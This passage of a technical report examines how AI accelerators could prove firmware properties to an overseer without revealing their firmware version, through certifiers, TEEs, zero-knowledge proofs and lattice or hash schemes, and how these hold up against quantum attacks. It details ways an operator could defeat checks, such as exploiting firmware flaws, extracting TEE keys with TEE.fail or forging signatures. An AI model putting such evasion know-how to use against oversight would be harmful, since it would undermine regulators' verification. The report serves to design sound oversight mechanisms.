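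On 10 May, a researcher discovers that a command turns on debug access in version 4. The certifier withdraws its endorsement of version 4 and finds that the other six versions don't have the flaw, so only the 1,000 accelerators with version 4 fail attestation. By 20 May, operators have moved 800 of them to version 7.

| Date | Event | Accelerators that pass with the maker's reference values | Accelerators that pass with certified properties |
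|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The certifier has approved versions 1 to 6 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 April | Operators install version 7 on 2,000 accelerators | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| 22 April | The certifier approves version 7 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 May | The certifier withdraws its approval of version 4 | 10,000, until the maker or regulator rejects version 4 | 9,000 |
| 20 May | Operators have updated 800 of the 1,000 affected accelerators | The same | 9,800 |

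The regulator could have removed version 4 from its own list just as quickly if it had heard of the flaw and understood it. A certifier, which has read the source code, takes on the responsibility for noticing and assessing flaws. A maker that judges its own firmware has the same knowledge but may be reluctant to disqualify a thousand of its customers' chips.

Updating the 800 accelerators may also limit the damage from stolen keys. If the chips derive their attestation keys from firmware measurements, as the H100 does, and those measurements cover the updated part, a key stolen under version 4 cannot sign for version 7. This protection fails if the attacker also obtained the fused secret or the device identity key.

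After the withdrawal, the regulator also wants to know which accelerators ran version 4 in March and April, because someone may have used the flaw before 10 May. It can search for them if it stored exact measurements. But if it received only yes-or-no answers, its records show 1,000 accelerators that passed in March like all the others. It can identify the 200 that still fail on 20 May, but it would miss any operator that updated between two monthly checks unless the checking service had kept the original reports.

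## Could an AI accelerator prove a property without revealing its firmware version?

An accelerator could do this in three ways, two of which need no change to the chip. The chip already signs a report from which a checker can establish the property, so the operator only has to convince an overseer without revealing that report. A program in a TEE on the server could read the report and disclose only the property. Alternatively, the operator could give a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid report from approved firmware. The third way would require the chip maker to write firmware that signs a commitment to the configuration.

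### Who takes which role

The accelerator's security core takes the place of the TPM. On NVIDIA's H100, that core is a small processor called the GSP, which answers attestation requests. The operator's server is the host, and the overseer is the verifier.

The 2006 protocol's division of trust suits data centres better than it suited PCs. Chen and colleagues needed a trusted component on the PC to keep its configuration secret. In a data centre, the operator who wants that secrecy also runs the server. The overseer distrusts the operator, but the protocol does not rely on an honest host to prevent forgery.

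The accelerator's security core is a poorer match for the TPM because it runs some of the firmware that it measures. A TPM is a separate chip whose own firmware is not part of the configuration it reports. Suppose version 4 of the accelerator's firmware has a flaw that lets the operator run its own code on the core. The core could then sign a commitment to version 7 while still running version 4. Ordinary attestation prevents this because the chip's attestation key depends on its firmware and the key's certificate identifies that firmware. A design that hides the certificate from the overseer must provide this protection another way.

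### What the certificates reveal

According to NVIDIA's documentation, the last two certificates in the chain for its BlueField-3 network processor contain SHA-384 hashes. One covers the hardware configuration and the first stage of the firmware, and the other covers the runtime firmware. An overseer with a list of known hashes could identify the firmware version from the certificates, even without seeing the measurements.

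Removing the hashes would not be enough to hide the firmware version, because the attestation key changes when the measured firmware changes. If a maker released version 7 on 1 April and a chip's key changed on 3 April, the overseer could guess that the operator had installed version 7.

The H100's chain also includes a model certificate and a device identity certificate that is unique to each chip. The overseer usually needs this information, because if accelerators attested anonymously, an operator with one sound accelerator and 9,999 flawed ones could use the sound one for all 10,000 attestations. The simplest arrangement is to show the overseer the device identity certificate and hide the attestation certificate and the report, which both depend on the firmware.

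If the operator has to hide serial numbers too, the overseer needs another way to count chips. *zk-X509* (Bak, 2026) describes a system for proving that one holds an ordinary digital certificate. It uses a number called a nullifier, derived from a signature made with the certificate's private key. The same certificate always produces the same nullifier, so nobody can register twice, but the nullifier does not reveal which certificate produced it. An accelerator could not use its attestation key for this, because each firmware update would give the chip a new nullifier and the operator could count it twice. The maker would have to add a function that derives the nullifier from the chip's fused secret.

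### Reports with many measurements

The 2006 and 2008 protocols represent the configuration as one number, but an H100 report has 64 measurement records. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, these records cover the VBIOS, the chip's fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. Fuses can differ between two chips that run the same software.

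Suppose six VBIOS versions and 20 driver releases can be combined in 120 ways. As NVIDIA warned, repairing a faulty memory channel on a Hopper GPU also changes its measurements. If a repair could disable any one of 16 channels, each chip would be in one of 17 states, counting the unrepaired state, and there would be 2,040 configurations. A certifier that signed whole configurations would need 2,040 certificates. A ring signature over all 2,040 configurations would take 98 kilobytes with 384-bit numbers.

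Committing to each part separately avoids the multiplication. The certifier would approve 6 + 20 + 17 = 43 values, and three ring signatures would take about 2.2 kilobytes in total. NVIDIA's checking program already does something similar when it compares each record with the allowed values for that record. However, the certifier has to be sure that the property holds for every combination of approved parts.

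Some records have to stay out of the commitment. One measurement on an NVIDIA network card is a hash of "instance-based hardware configuration", which NVIDIA leaves out of its reference manifest. If this hash differed on each of 10,000 cards, every card would have its own configuration, and a list of configurations would not be useful. The chip would also have to sign a statement of which records the commitment covers, because otherwise the host could include only harmless records.

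### New firmware that signs a commitment

Only the maker can add a commitment command, because the chip runs only firmware that the maker has signed. Distributing the updated firmware would be easier than updating TPMs was. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA typically bundles the security core's firmware with its driver releases, and the driver loads it when the GPU starts.

The H100 loads this firmware in two stages, and the first stage checks the second before running it. The maker could use this division to stop flawed runtime firmware from lying about its own version:

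1. At start-up, the first stage measures the runtime firmware and hashes the relevant measurements into one number, cs.
2. It picks a random r and computes the commitment C = g^cs · h^r.
3. It creates a new key pair and signs the public key together with C.
4. It gives the private key to the runtime firmware, and C and r to the server.
5. When the overseer sends a nonce, the runtime firmware signs it with the new key.
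6. The server proves that C contains an approved configuration.

An operator who exploited a flaw in version 4 could misuse the new key, but the first stage has already tied that key to a commitment to version 4. The key changes at every restart, so a new key is no longer evidence of a firmware update. The overseer still learns the exact hash of the first stage, much as it learns the exact boot loader in the design by Kühn and colleagues. The maker should therefore keep this stage small and change it rarely.

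The runtime firmware could sign the current debug setting along with the nonce. The network card mentioned above already reports its debug status as a plain 32-bit field, and the expected value in NVIDIA's manifest is zero. Such a field is reliable only if the firmware reports the setting correctly, which the proof about C would establish.

#### The 2006 parameters with longer hashes

Chen and colleagues chose their parameters for 160-bit hashes. They require

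bits in Q > bits in cs + bits in the challenge + 80 + 2

The rule stops a host from using two different numbers in the certificate and commitment equations, which belong to different groups.

NVIDIA's devices use 384-bit hashes, which raise the limit from 402 bits to 850. Common elliptic curves have orders of 256, 384 or 521 bits, so the commitment could not use them. The chip would have to calculate modulo a large prime P, as in the original protocol.

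The hashes can be shorter, though. The first stage could compress its measurements into a 256-bit cs, and with a 128-bit challenge a cheating host would still have a one in 2^128 chance of succeeding per attempt.

| Bits in cs | Bits in the challenge | Q must have more than |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 160 | 402 bits |
| 384 | 384 | 850 bits |
| 256 | 256 | 594 bits |
| 256 | 128 | 466 bits |

The parameters in the last row would fit a 521-bit curve. Even with 384-bit hashes, the attestation would not be very long. If n and P both have 3,072 bits and e grows to about 600 bits, the message takes about 1.8 kilobytes, including one P-384 signature from the chip. (P-384 is a standard elliptic curve with a 384-bit order.)

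#### BBS signatures

A newer kind of certificate makes the rule for Q unnecessary. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) distinguishes two ways to build credentials that a holder can use without showing them. The first starts from a signature designed for the purpose, and the second combines an ordinary signature with a general-purpose proof. The first kind includes the Camenisch-Lysyanskaya signatures that the 2006 protocol uses and BBS signatures, named after Boneh, Boyen and Shacham.

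BBS uses a group of prime order q that supports pairings. The certifier has a secret number x. To certify that cs has the property ps, it picks a random e and computes

B = g0 · g1^cs · g2^ps

A = B^(1/(x + e))

To hide the certificate (A, e), the host picks a random s and computes Â = A^s and B̂ = B^s · Â^(−e). If the certificate is genuine, B̂ equals Â^x. The certifier publishes a value that lets anyone check this with a pairing without learning x. The host also proves in zero knowledge that it computed B̂ correctly from the same cs as in C.

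For example, in the group of 11 numbers mod 23 with g0 = 2, g1 = 9 and g2 = 3, setting cs = 3 and ps = 2 gives B = 2 · 9^3 · 3^2 = 12. If x = 4 and e = 3, the certifier needs the 7th root of 12, which is A = 12^8 = 8 because 7 · 8 = 1 mod 11. With s = 5, the host sends Â = 8^5 = 16 and B̂ = 12^5 · 16^(−3) = 9, which equals 16^4 mod 23.

The commitment can use the same group, so all exponents are taken modulo the same q, and cs then represents the same value in both equations. On BLS12-381, a common pairing-friendly curve, q needs only about 255 bits. The certificate takes 80 bytes. The proof, C and one P-384 signature together take about 480 bytes, roughly a quarter of the size with the 2006 method.

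Pointcheval-Sanders signatures are a similar option. *OrionLink* (2026) uses them for anonymous log-ins, where users randomise a signature and prove statements about the values they keep hidden.

A lack of hardware support has held such schemes back on phones. Biometric Update's *Google researchers build zero knowledge proof scheme with mDocs* reports that tying credentials to the device with BBS+, a variant of BBS, would require updates to every device's secure element and operating system. An accelerator would need fewer changes, because the chip only has to compute C on the pairing-friendly curve and can sign it with its usual kind of key. The server can compute everything else.

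### A program in a TEE on the server

A TEE can hide the firmware version without the chip maker's help. The operator runs a public checking program in a TEE on the server's processor:

1. The overseer sends the program a nonce.
2. The program passes the nonce to the accelerator and receives its certificates and report.
3. It carries out the usual checks, including whether the firmware hash in the certificate matches the report.
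4. It looks for a property certificate for that configuration.
5. It puts a hash of the nonce, the chip's identity and the property into the TEE's own report, which the processor signs.
6. The overseer checks the TEE's report against the measurement of the public program.

This design is Sadeghi and Stüble's attestation service with a TEE in place of the security kernel. The overseer never sees the attestation certificate, but the program checks it, so an operator with a key stolen from firmware version 4 still cannot successfully claim to run version 7.

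Imamura calls a TEE report of this kind a Confidential Computing Proof, a term from Russinovich and colleagues. Like a zero-knowledge proof, the TEE report shows that a secret input (here, the accelerator's report) passes a public test, but the guarantee comes from hardware instead of mathematics.

Much of the necessary software exists. When a server combines Intel TDX with an NVIDIA GPU, Intel's attestation service sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own. NVIDIA's result contains the driver and VBIOS versions, so the new program would have to reveal only the property and the chip's identity.

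The extra time should be small. *EnclaveX* (2026) added another layer of attestation to a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H200. Over 100 runs, this made the complete procedure about 1% longer. The checker skipped GPU measurements that it did not recognise, but comparing a few more hashes would add very little time.

The weakness is that the operator owns the server, so it has physical access and could extract the processor's signing key with the TEE.fail attack. With that one key, the operator could sign "debug access is off" for all 10,000 accelerators, whatever firmware they ran.

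Imamura advises letting a neutral party host such programs, which would help here. The checking program needs the accelerator's report but not the accelerator itself, so it could run at a cloud company that neither side controls. The operator would encrypt each report and send it there. The overseer would have to trust the company not to extract the key, and the operator would have to trust it not to leak firmware versions.

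A program on the operator's own server has the one advantage that it can also check the kernel driver. The user who started the forum thread had loaded a modified driver module and found that GPU attestation still passed. The reply confirmed that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. If a property depends on that driver, the TEE that runs the driver has to attest to it.

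### A general-purpose proof over the ordinary report

A general-purpose proof lets the operator show that it has a valid report without relying on a TEE. The usual tool is a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which runs an ordinary program on secret input and produces a proof that the program ran correctly. The program would make the same checks as the TEE's program, and the overseer would see only the nonce, the chip's identity and the result.

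A long list of approved configurations is no obstacle if it goes into a Merkle tree. The tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. The overseer knows the root. Inside the proof, the program recomputes the path from the chip's configuration to the root, which takes 10 hashes for 1,024 entries and 20 for about a million. Bak uses such a tree to hide which authority issued a user's certificate, and estimates that it accounts for less than 1% of the total computation.

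Checking signatures takes the most computation. NVIDIA specifies P-384 signatures and SHA-384 hashes for components such as the management controllers in its systems, and the estimates below assume the GPU uses them too.

#### Proofs that already exist

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE-like cloud service, are a close comparison. According to Marlin's *On-chain verification of AWS Nitro Enclave attestations*, Nitro reports and their certificates also use P-384 and SHA-384. Espresso's *ZK Attestation Verification* describes a working service that proves that Nitro reports are valid, so that a blockchain can check them cheaply. Each proof cost about $0.13 to generate at January 2026 prices. At that rate, one proof a month for each of 10,000 accelerators would cost about $1,300 a month.

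Espresso has an outside network of computers generate its proofs, which suits it because it wants cheap checks, not secrecy. Bak points out that a third party that generates a proof sees the proof's private inputs, so an operator that wants to hide its firmware would have to generate the proofs itself.

#### Proving times

Bak measured the work in cycles, the steps the zkVM executes. A program that checked three signatures took 11.8 million cycles on the P-256 curve and 47.8 million on P-384. Generating the P-256 proof took about five minutes on an Apple M1 processor. Bak did not time the P-384 version, but if time grows in proportion to cycles, it would take about 20 minutes.

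The number of signatures inside the proof depends on how much of the certificate chain the overseer may see. The times in the table are scaled from Bak's five-minute result.

| What the overseer sees | P-384 signatures in the proof | Cycles | Time on an Apple M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual chip | 2 | 32 million | 14 minutes |
| The model and the issuer of the chip's certificate | 3 | 48 million | 20 minutes |
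| Only that NVIDIA made the chip | 5 | 80 million | 34 minutes |

Proving that NVIDIA has not revoked the hidden attestation certificate would require at least one more signature check, or about seven minutes.

These times are fine for a monthly inspection, though they would be too long for unlocking a phone. If the overseer sees the device identity certificate, 10,000 proofs would keep four M1 computers busy for most of the month. The operator could also use its own accelerators to generate the proofs. Marlin's *Attestation Verifier* proves Nitro reports in a zkVM called RISC Zero. It requires an NVIDIA GPU by default, and Marlin warns that a CPU could take hours.

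The proofs are easy to check. In tests with RISC Zero, *Prezta* (2026) produced proofs of 238 to 250 kilobytes, each of which took about 15 milliseconds to verify. For 10,000 accelerators, the overseer would download up to 2.5 gigabytes and spend about two and a half minutes checking them. A further step can compress each proof to 256 bytes, but it requires more work from the operator. Generating a proof also takes a minimum amount of time, as even an empty program took 3.8 seconds to prove.

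#### Faster proofs for one task

Specialised proof systems are much faster. *Vega* (Kaviani and Setty, 2026) reports taking 92 milliseconds to prove a statement about a 1,920-byte credential and 23 milliseconds to verify the proof. Microsoft's *Vega*, a shorter account of the same system, attributes this speed to doing the calculations in the same number field as the signature. Checking the signature then takes little computation, and SHA-256 hashing becomes the largest part of the work.

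An accelerator version would need a proof system matched to P-384's field and a new circuit for SHA-384. The inputs would also be longer, since 64 hashes of 384 bits take 3,072 bytes, not counting the certificates. Even if these changes made the proof a hundred times slower than Vega's, it would still take under ten seconds.

Two other systems suggest that such times are realistic. *crescent longfellow showdown* (2025) reports a time of 1.17 seconds for Google's Longfellow on a Pixel 6 phone. It also describes Microsoft's Crescent, which takes 20 to 140 seconds to prepare each credential once, so that later proofs need less computation. An accelerator's certificates stay the same between firmware updates, so an operator could prepare that part of the proof once and add only the new report each month.

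Writing a P-384 circuit by hand is a large job. To check one signature, crema-labs' *ecdsa-p384-circom* needs 4.4 million constraints, the basic equations of such a proof. Its developers warn that nobody has audited the code.

That warning matters because the overseer has to trust both the proof system and the program it runs. A bug in either could let the operator prove a false statement, and the overseer would have no report to check it against. Marlin's program, for instance, does not verify certificate extensions because its developers considered this unnecessary. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 certificates store their firmware hashes in an extension, so a program that ignored extensions would skip the check that ties the key to the firmware.

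#### How the three placements compare

Imamura rejected zero-knowledge proofs for auditing source code because they require more resources as the computation grows. Checking a report takes far less computation than an audit, so this objection is much weaker here.

| | New firmware | TEE | General-purpose proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the change | The chip maker | Any software developer | Any software developer |
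| What the overseer must trust besides the accelerator | The certifier, and the maker's new first stage | The certifier, the TEE, the checking program and whoever hosts it | The certifier, the proof system and the program it runs |
| Extra time per attestation | A few calculations on the chip and a short proof on the server | About 1%, judging by EnclaveX | About 14 minutes on an M1, probably seconds with a specialised system |
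| Message size | 0.5 to 1.8 kilobytes | A few kilobytes | About 250 kilobytes, or 256 bytes after compression |

A TEE at a neutral host is the easiest choice for an operator that has to start now. If the operator and the overseer cannot agree on a host, they can use a general-purpose proof instead, with acceptable overhead. New firmware would give the smallest messages without a TEE or a large proof program, but neither the operator nor the overseer can write it.

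### When a short public list is enough

If the maker adds the commitment, the server still has to prove that C contains an approved configuration. A ring signature over a public list of firmware versions can do this without property certificates or pairings. It also has no rule like the one for Q, because all its calculations take place in one group, which could be P-384. The server would have to use the version of the ring signature that prevents the forgery possible in the published 2008 protocol.

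For seven firmware versions, the ring signature takes 8 · 48 = 384 bytes. With C and one P-384 signature from the chip, the total is 529 bytes, about the same as with BBS. A list of 120 combinations would take about 6 kilobytes, which is still practical.

The list is enough if the overseer is willing to decide which versions have the property, and if one measurement or a few independent ones cover the relevant firmware. The accelerators should also be spread fairly evenly across the versions. In the example with 10,000 accelerators, half ran version 6 in March, so an overseer who guessed version 6 would be right half the time without any attestation.

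The chip could also check its configuration against the list and sign yes or no. The memory and speed limits that led Chen and colleagues to reject this design for TPMs should not matter for a 336-byte list on an accelerator. But if runtime firmware did the check, it could sign a false answer about itself. The first stage could sign a correct answer, but it runs only at start-up, so each new list would require a restart. With a commitment C from the first stage, the server can make a ring signature for a new list at any time, and flawed runtime firmware cannot change the configuration inside C.

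## Do these protocols survive quantum computers?

The protocols survive only in part. A large quantum computer could forge attestations in both the 2006 and 2008 protocols, so verifiers could no longer trust new attestations. But it could not work out the configuration behind most attestations recorded earlier.

Both results follow from Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, which lets a quantum computer factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms. Nobody has yet built a machine large enough to break real keys this way, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

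### Forging new attestations

In the 2006 protocol, an attacker could begin by factoring the certifier's public number n, which is 77 = 7 · 11 in the earlier example. From the factors, the attacker learns that powers of 4 repeat after (7 − 1)/2 · (11 − 1)/2 = 15 steps, and uses this to find the certifier's secret exponent, 8. The attacker can then compute A = 36^8 = 71 mod 77. Together with e = 17 and v = 140, A forms a valid certificate for configuration 7, which the certifier never approved.

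A host that knew a, the exponent for which g = h^a, could cheat in either protocol by opening the TPM's commitment as any configuration. Since all platforms can share n, g and h, computing a once could be enough to attack all of them.

The attacker could also forge the chip's own signature, which would defeat binary attestation just as easily. The most valuable target would be the manufacturer's root key, which would let the attacker certify chips that don't exist.

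An attestation that a verifier checked before quantum computers could forge it is still good evidence, but only if the verifier can show when it received the attestation. Otherwise, someone could later produce a perfect forgery with an old date. An overseer could prevent this by publishing a hash of its new records each month, because Shor's algorithm does not break hash functions.

### Reading old attestations

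An eavesdropper can record an attestation today and analyse it decades later. Under the 2008 protocol, this would not reveal the configuration, because the message hides it perfectly. The 2006 protocol without its withdrawal check also hides the configuration almost perfectly, because the secrecy of its proofs does not depend on how much computing power the eavesdropper has. The BBS version for accelerators has the same advantage.

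These guarantees require the host and the chip to draw their random numbers from the right range, but the published instructions give the wrong one. In Chen and colleagues' 2008 protocol, the host picks challenges for the other list entries from all 160-bit numbers, but the challenge for its own entry is always below Q. A verifier can therefore rule out any entry whose challenge is Q or more, even without a quantum computer. If Q is three quarters of 2^160, each attestation rules out about a quarter of the other entries. After 25 attestations against the same list of 100, the platform's own entry would probably be the only one left.

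The 2006 protocol also draws r from too wide a range, which makes some values twice as likely as others. A quantum attacker might exploit this bias after recording many attestations from one platform. Choosing all these numbers uniformly between 0 and Q − 1 solves both problems.

#### Why the withdrawal check is an exception

To show that its configuration is not on the withdrawn list, a platform using the 2006 protocol also sends F = f^r. An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can use F to open a recorded attestation:

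1. Exactly one r between 0 and Q − 1 gives F, because f generates a group of Q numbers. The attacker computes this r.
2. The attacker divides C by h^r, which leaves g^cs.
3. The attacker computes the discrete logarithm of g^cs to the base g. The result is cs itself, because cs is smaller than Q.

The earlier commitment C = 3 used P = 23, g = 9, h = 2, cs = 3 and r = 4. If f = 3, the host sends F = 3^4 = 12 mod 23. The attacker finds r = 4 from F, computes 3/2^4 = 16 mod 23, and recognises 16 as 9^3, so cs = 3. From C alone, cs = 7 with r = 6 would have been equally possible, but F rules it out because 3^6 is 16 mod 23, not 12.

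Using a separate β for each withdrawn configuration, which prevents the leak described earlier, does not help here. The host can instead omit F and prove the inequality differently. For each withdrawn cs_j, it computes u = 1/(cs − cs_j) and w = −r · u mod Q. It then proves in zero knowledge that it knows a u and a w for which

g = G_j^u · h^w mod P

where G_j = C/g^cs_j, as before. For the withdrawn configuration 5, G_j = 9, u = 5 and w = 2, and 9^5 · 2^2 mod 23 is indeed 9. If cs equalled cs_j, G_j would be a power of h, and the host would have to know a to satisfy the equation.

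This proof reveals nothing else about cs, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. Each withdrawn configuration adds two 403-bit numbers to the proof, so a list of 50 takes about 5 kilobytes instead of 10.7.

#### Other recordings that an attacker could open

The pairing-based protocol by Yue and colleagues would lose its privacy completely, since that depends on nobody factoring the group order.

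A TEE at a neutral host has a less obvious weakness, because the operator has to send it the accelerator's full report. If that connection uses elliptic curves to agree on an encryption key, an eavesdropper can store the traffic and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. Coker (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that this risk is why agencies should prioritize new key-establishment methods for data that must stay secret for a long time.

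| Design | Could a quantum attacker open old recordings? | What has to change to prevent forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 protocol without the withdrawal check | No, with correctly drawn random numbers | Chip signature, commitment, certificate and proof |
| 2006 protocol with the withdrawal check | Yes, using F | The same |
| 2008 protocol | No, with correctly drawn random numbers | Chip signature, commitment and ring signature |
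| Yue and colleagues' protocol | Yes, by factoring the group order | Chip signature, commitment, certificate and proof |
| Policy-bound TPM key | No | Signatures of the chip and certifier |
| TEE at a neutral host | Yes, if the connection used elliptic curves | Signatures of the accelerator, processor and certifier |
| General-purpose proof based on hashes | Not by any known method | Signatures on the report and certificates inside the proof |

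### Replacing the chip's signature

Some designs need only new signature algorithms, for which standards already exist. The main one is ML-DSA, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024. *Performance Analysis of Quantum-Secure Digital Signature Algorithms in Blockchain* (2026) lists signature sizes of 2,420, 3,309 and 4,627 bytes for ML-DSA's three security levels. By comparison, a P-384 signature takes 96 bytes.

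At the highest security level, the keys and signatures in a report with five certificates would take about 41 kilobytes, compared with about 1 kilobyte for P-384. The monthly inspection of 10,000 accelerators would need about 400 megabytes, which is manageable.

Hardware support has also begun to appear outside the TPM specification. Caliptra, an open-source security core that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed for data-centre chips, added hardware for ML-DSA in version 2.0.

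Accelerators already in service are harder to convert because their identity keys are in fuses. A maker might be able to write firmware that derives an ML-DSA key from a chip's fused secret. The maker would have to certify the new key while the old one was still trustworthy. Otherwise, an attacker with a quantum computer could impersonate the chip and get a key of the attacker's own certified.

### Replacing the hidden certificate

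Most research on quantum-safe anonymous attestation has used lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers believe certain problems about short distances in these grids are hard even for quantum computers. One such problem, learning with errors (LWE), is to find a secret from many linear equations whose results contain small random errors. Another, short integer solution (SIS), is to find small numbers that solve a system of linear equations.

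*Direct anonymous attestation from lattices* presented a lattice-based scheme for direct anonymous attestation (DAA) in 2017. In 2019, *A Framework for Efficient Lattice based DAA* reduced the signature to about 2 megabytes, at least a hundred times smaller than in earlier quantum-safe schemes. *Collaborative, Segregated NIZK (CoSNIZK) and More Efficient Lattice-Based Direct Anonymous Attestation* still described the vast majority of quantum-safe designs as only theoretical. A lattice version of EPID, the anonymous signature behind Intel's SGX, signed up to 1.4 times as fast as a comparable DAA scheme and verified up to 1.1 times as fast.

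All these schemes hide which device signed, but they don't hide which configuration it runs. Adapting them to do so should be possible, since the 2006 protocol adapted DAA in the same way. This may be easier than building DAA, because the host knows cs and r and can compute the whole proof without the chip.

Anonymous credentials are a better starting point. A lattice-based credential system has reached sizes below 80 kilobytes, and its certificates can contain hidden values such as cs. Lattice group signatures could also replace the group signatures in Sadeghi and Stüble's design, where each approved configuration has its own private key. *Traceable Signatures from Lattices* (2025) describes lattice constructions as the most advanced quantum-safe group signatures.

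When the parties have agreed on a list, Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and Seiler's set membership proof can directly show that a value is on it without revealing which entry it is. They built a ring signature from this proof that takes 16 kilobytes for 32 entries and 22 kilobytes for about 33 million. An accelerator's firmware list is short, so the size of the proof would hardly matter.

#### A version built from hashes

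Hash functions can replace the commitment and the proof without using lattices:

1. The chip picks a random r, computes C = H(cs ‖ r) and signs C and the nonce with a quantum-safe signature.
2. The server makes a general-purpose proof that it knows a cs and an r that give C, and that cs is in the Merkle tree of approved configurations.
3. The overseer checks the proof and the chip's signature.

For 1,024 configurations, the proof covers only about a dozen hashes. Signature checks, the slow part of the earlier general-purpose proofs, happen outside this proof, so generating it should take a few seconds. The message would be about as long as before, but the overseer could not use the compressed format because it relies on pairings, which a quantum computer could break.

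The commitment does not hide cs perfectly, but a 384-bit r gives a large safety margin. The best general quantum search would take roughly 2^192 steps, the square root of the number of possible values of r.

This version needs new firmware. A general-purpose proof over an ordinary report doesn't, but a quantum attacker could forge the P-384 signatures in the report and then produce a correct proof that they are valid. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to sign with ML-DSA, and the proof would have to check that signature instead. ML-DSA uses numbers below 8,380,417, which may suit a zkVM better than P-384's 384-bit numbers.

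### Official deadlines

In October 2026, NIST published its final timetable, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). EconoTimes reports that it deprecates quantum-vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. The 2030 deprecation covers RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026).

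The most important federal systems have less time. Coker reports that Executive Order 14412 requires them to use quantum-safe key establishment by the end of 2030 and quantum-safe signatures by the end of 2031. If an attestation service for a federal regulator fell into this category, accelerators installed in December 2026 would need quantum-safe signatures within five years. NIST expects that adopting the new algorithms across all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years.

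*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. On 2 December 2026, US agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the switch.

### The November 2026 results on lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, which polynomials can describe compactly. Most practical lattice schemes use structured lattices because they allow much smaller keys. The size of a structured lattice depends on the degree n of its polynomials and its rank k, the number of polynomial components.

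For a fixed k, the algorithm's running time grows as n^O(log n), according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log2 n) from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas an attack that takes 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512. Doubling the degree n therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

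The attack's constants make it useless against today's standards. CIRG estimates that 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-DSA and ML-KEM, NIST's standard for key establishment. The speed-up applies as n grows, but these standards keep n at 256 and raise k to gain security. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them.

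CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but recommends continuing the switch to quantum-safe cryptography and choosing the highest security level each application can support. NIST (2026) assessed the results, remained confident in its standards and asked organisations to speed up their plans.

#### What this means for anonymous schemes

NIST's confidence in ML-DSA does not automatically extend to anonymous schemes built on lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank all strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. Designers of anonymous schemes often choose different values from ML-DSA's to make their zero-knowledge proofs work, so each scheme needs its own security estimate.

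The 2019 DAA scheme relies on Ring-SIS, Ring-LWE and NTRU. Ring-LWE is the case with k = 1, where designers usually gain security by raising n. The new result is therefore more directly relevant to such a scheme than to ML-DSA, at least if the scheme uses the same family of polynomials. Larger parameters may add less protection than the designers assumed, though the result is not a practical attack.

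Lattice schemes may also give up the best feature of the old protocols, whose Pedersen commitments keep the firmware secret even if someone later learns to compute discrete logarithms. Lattice schemes typically rely on SIS to resist forgery and on LWE for privacy. If someone later finds a practical attack on LWE, old recordings could reveal which firmware each accelerator ran.

CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. A hybrid is useful for the chip's signature, because an attacker would have to forge both a P-384 and an ML-DSA signature. But committing to the same configuration under two schemes weakens privacy, because an attacker can learn the configuration by breaking the hiding of either commitment.
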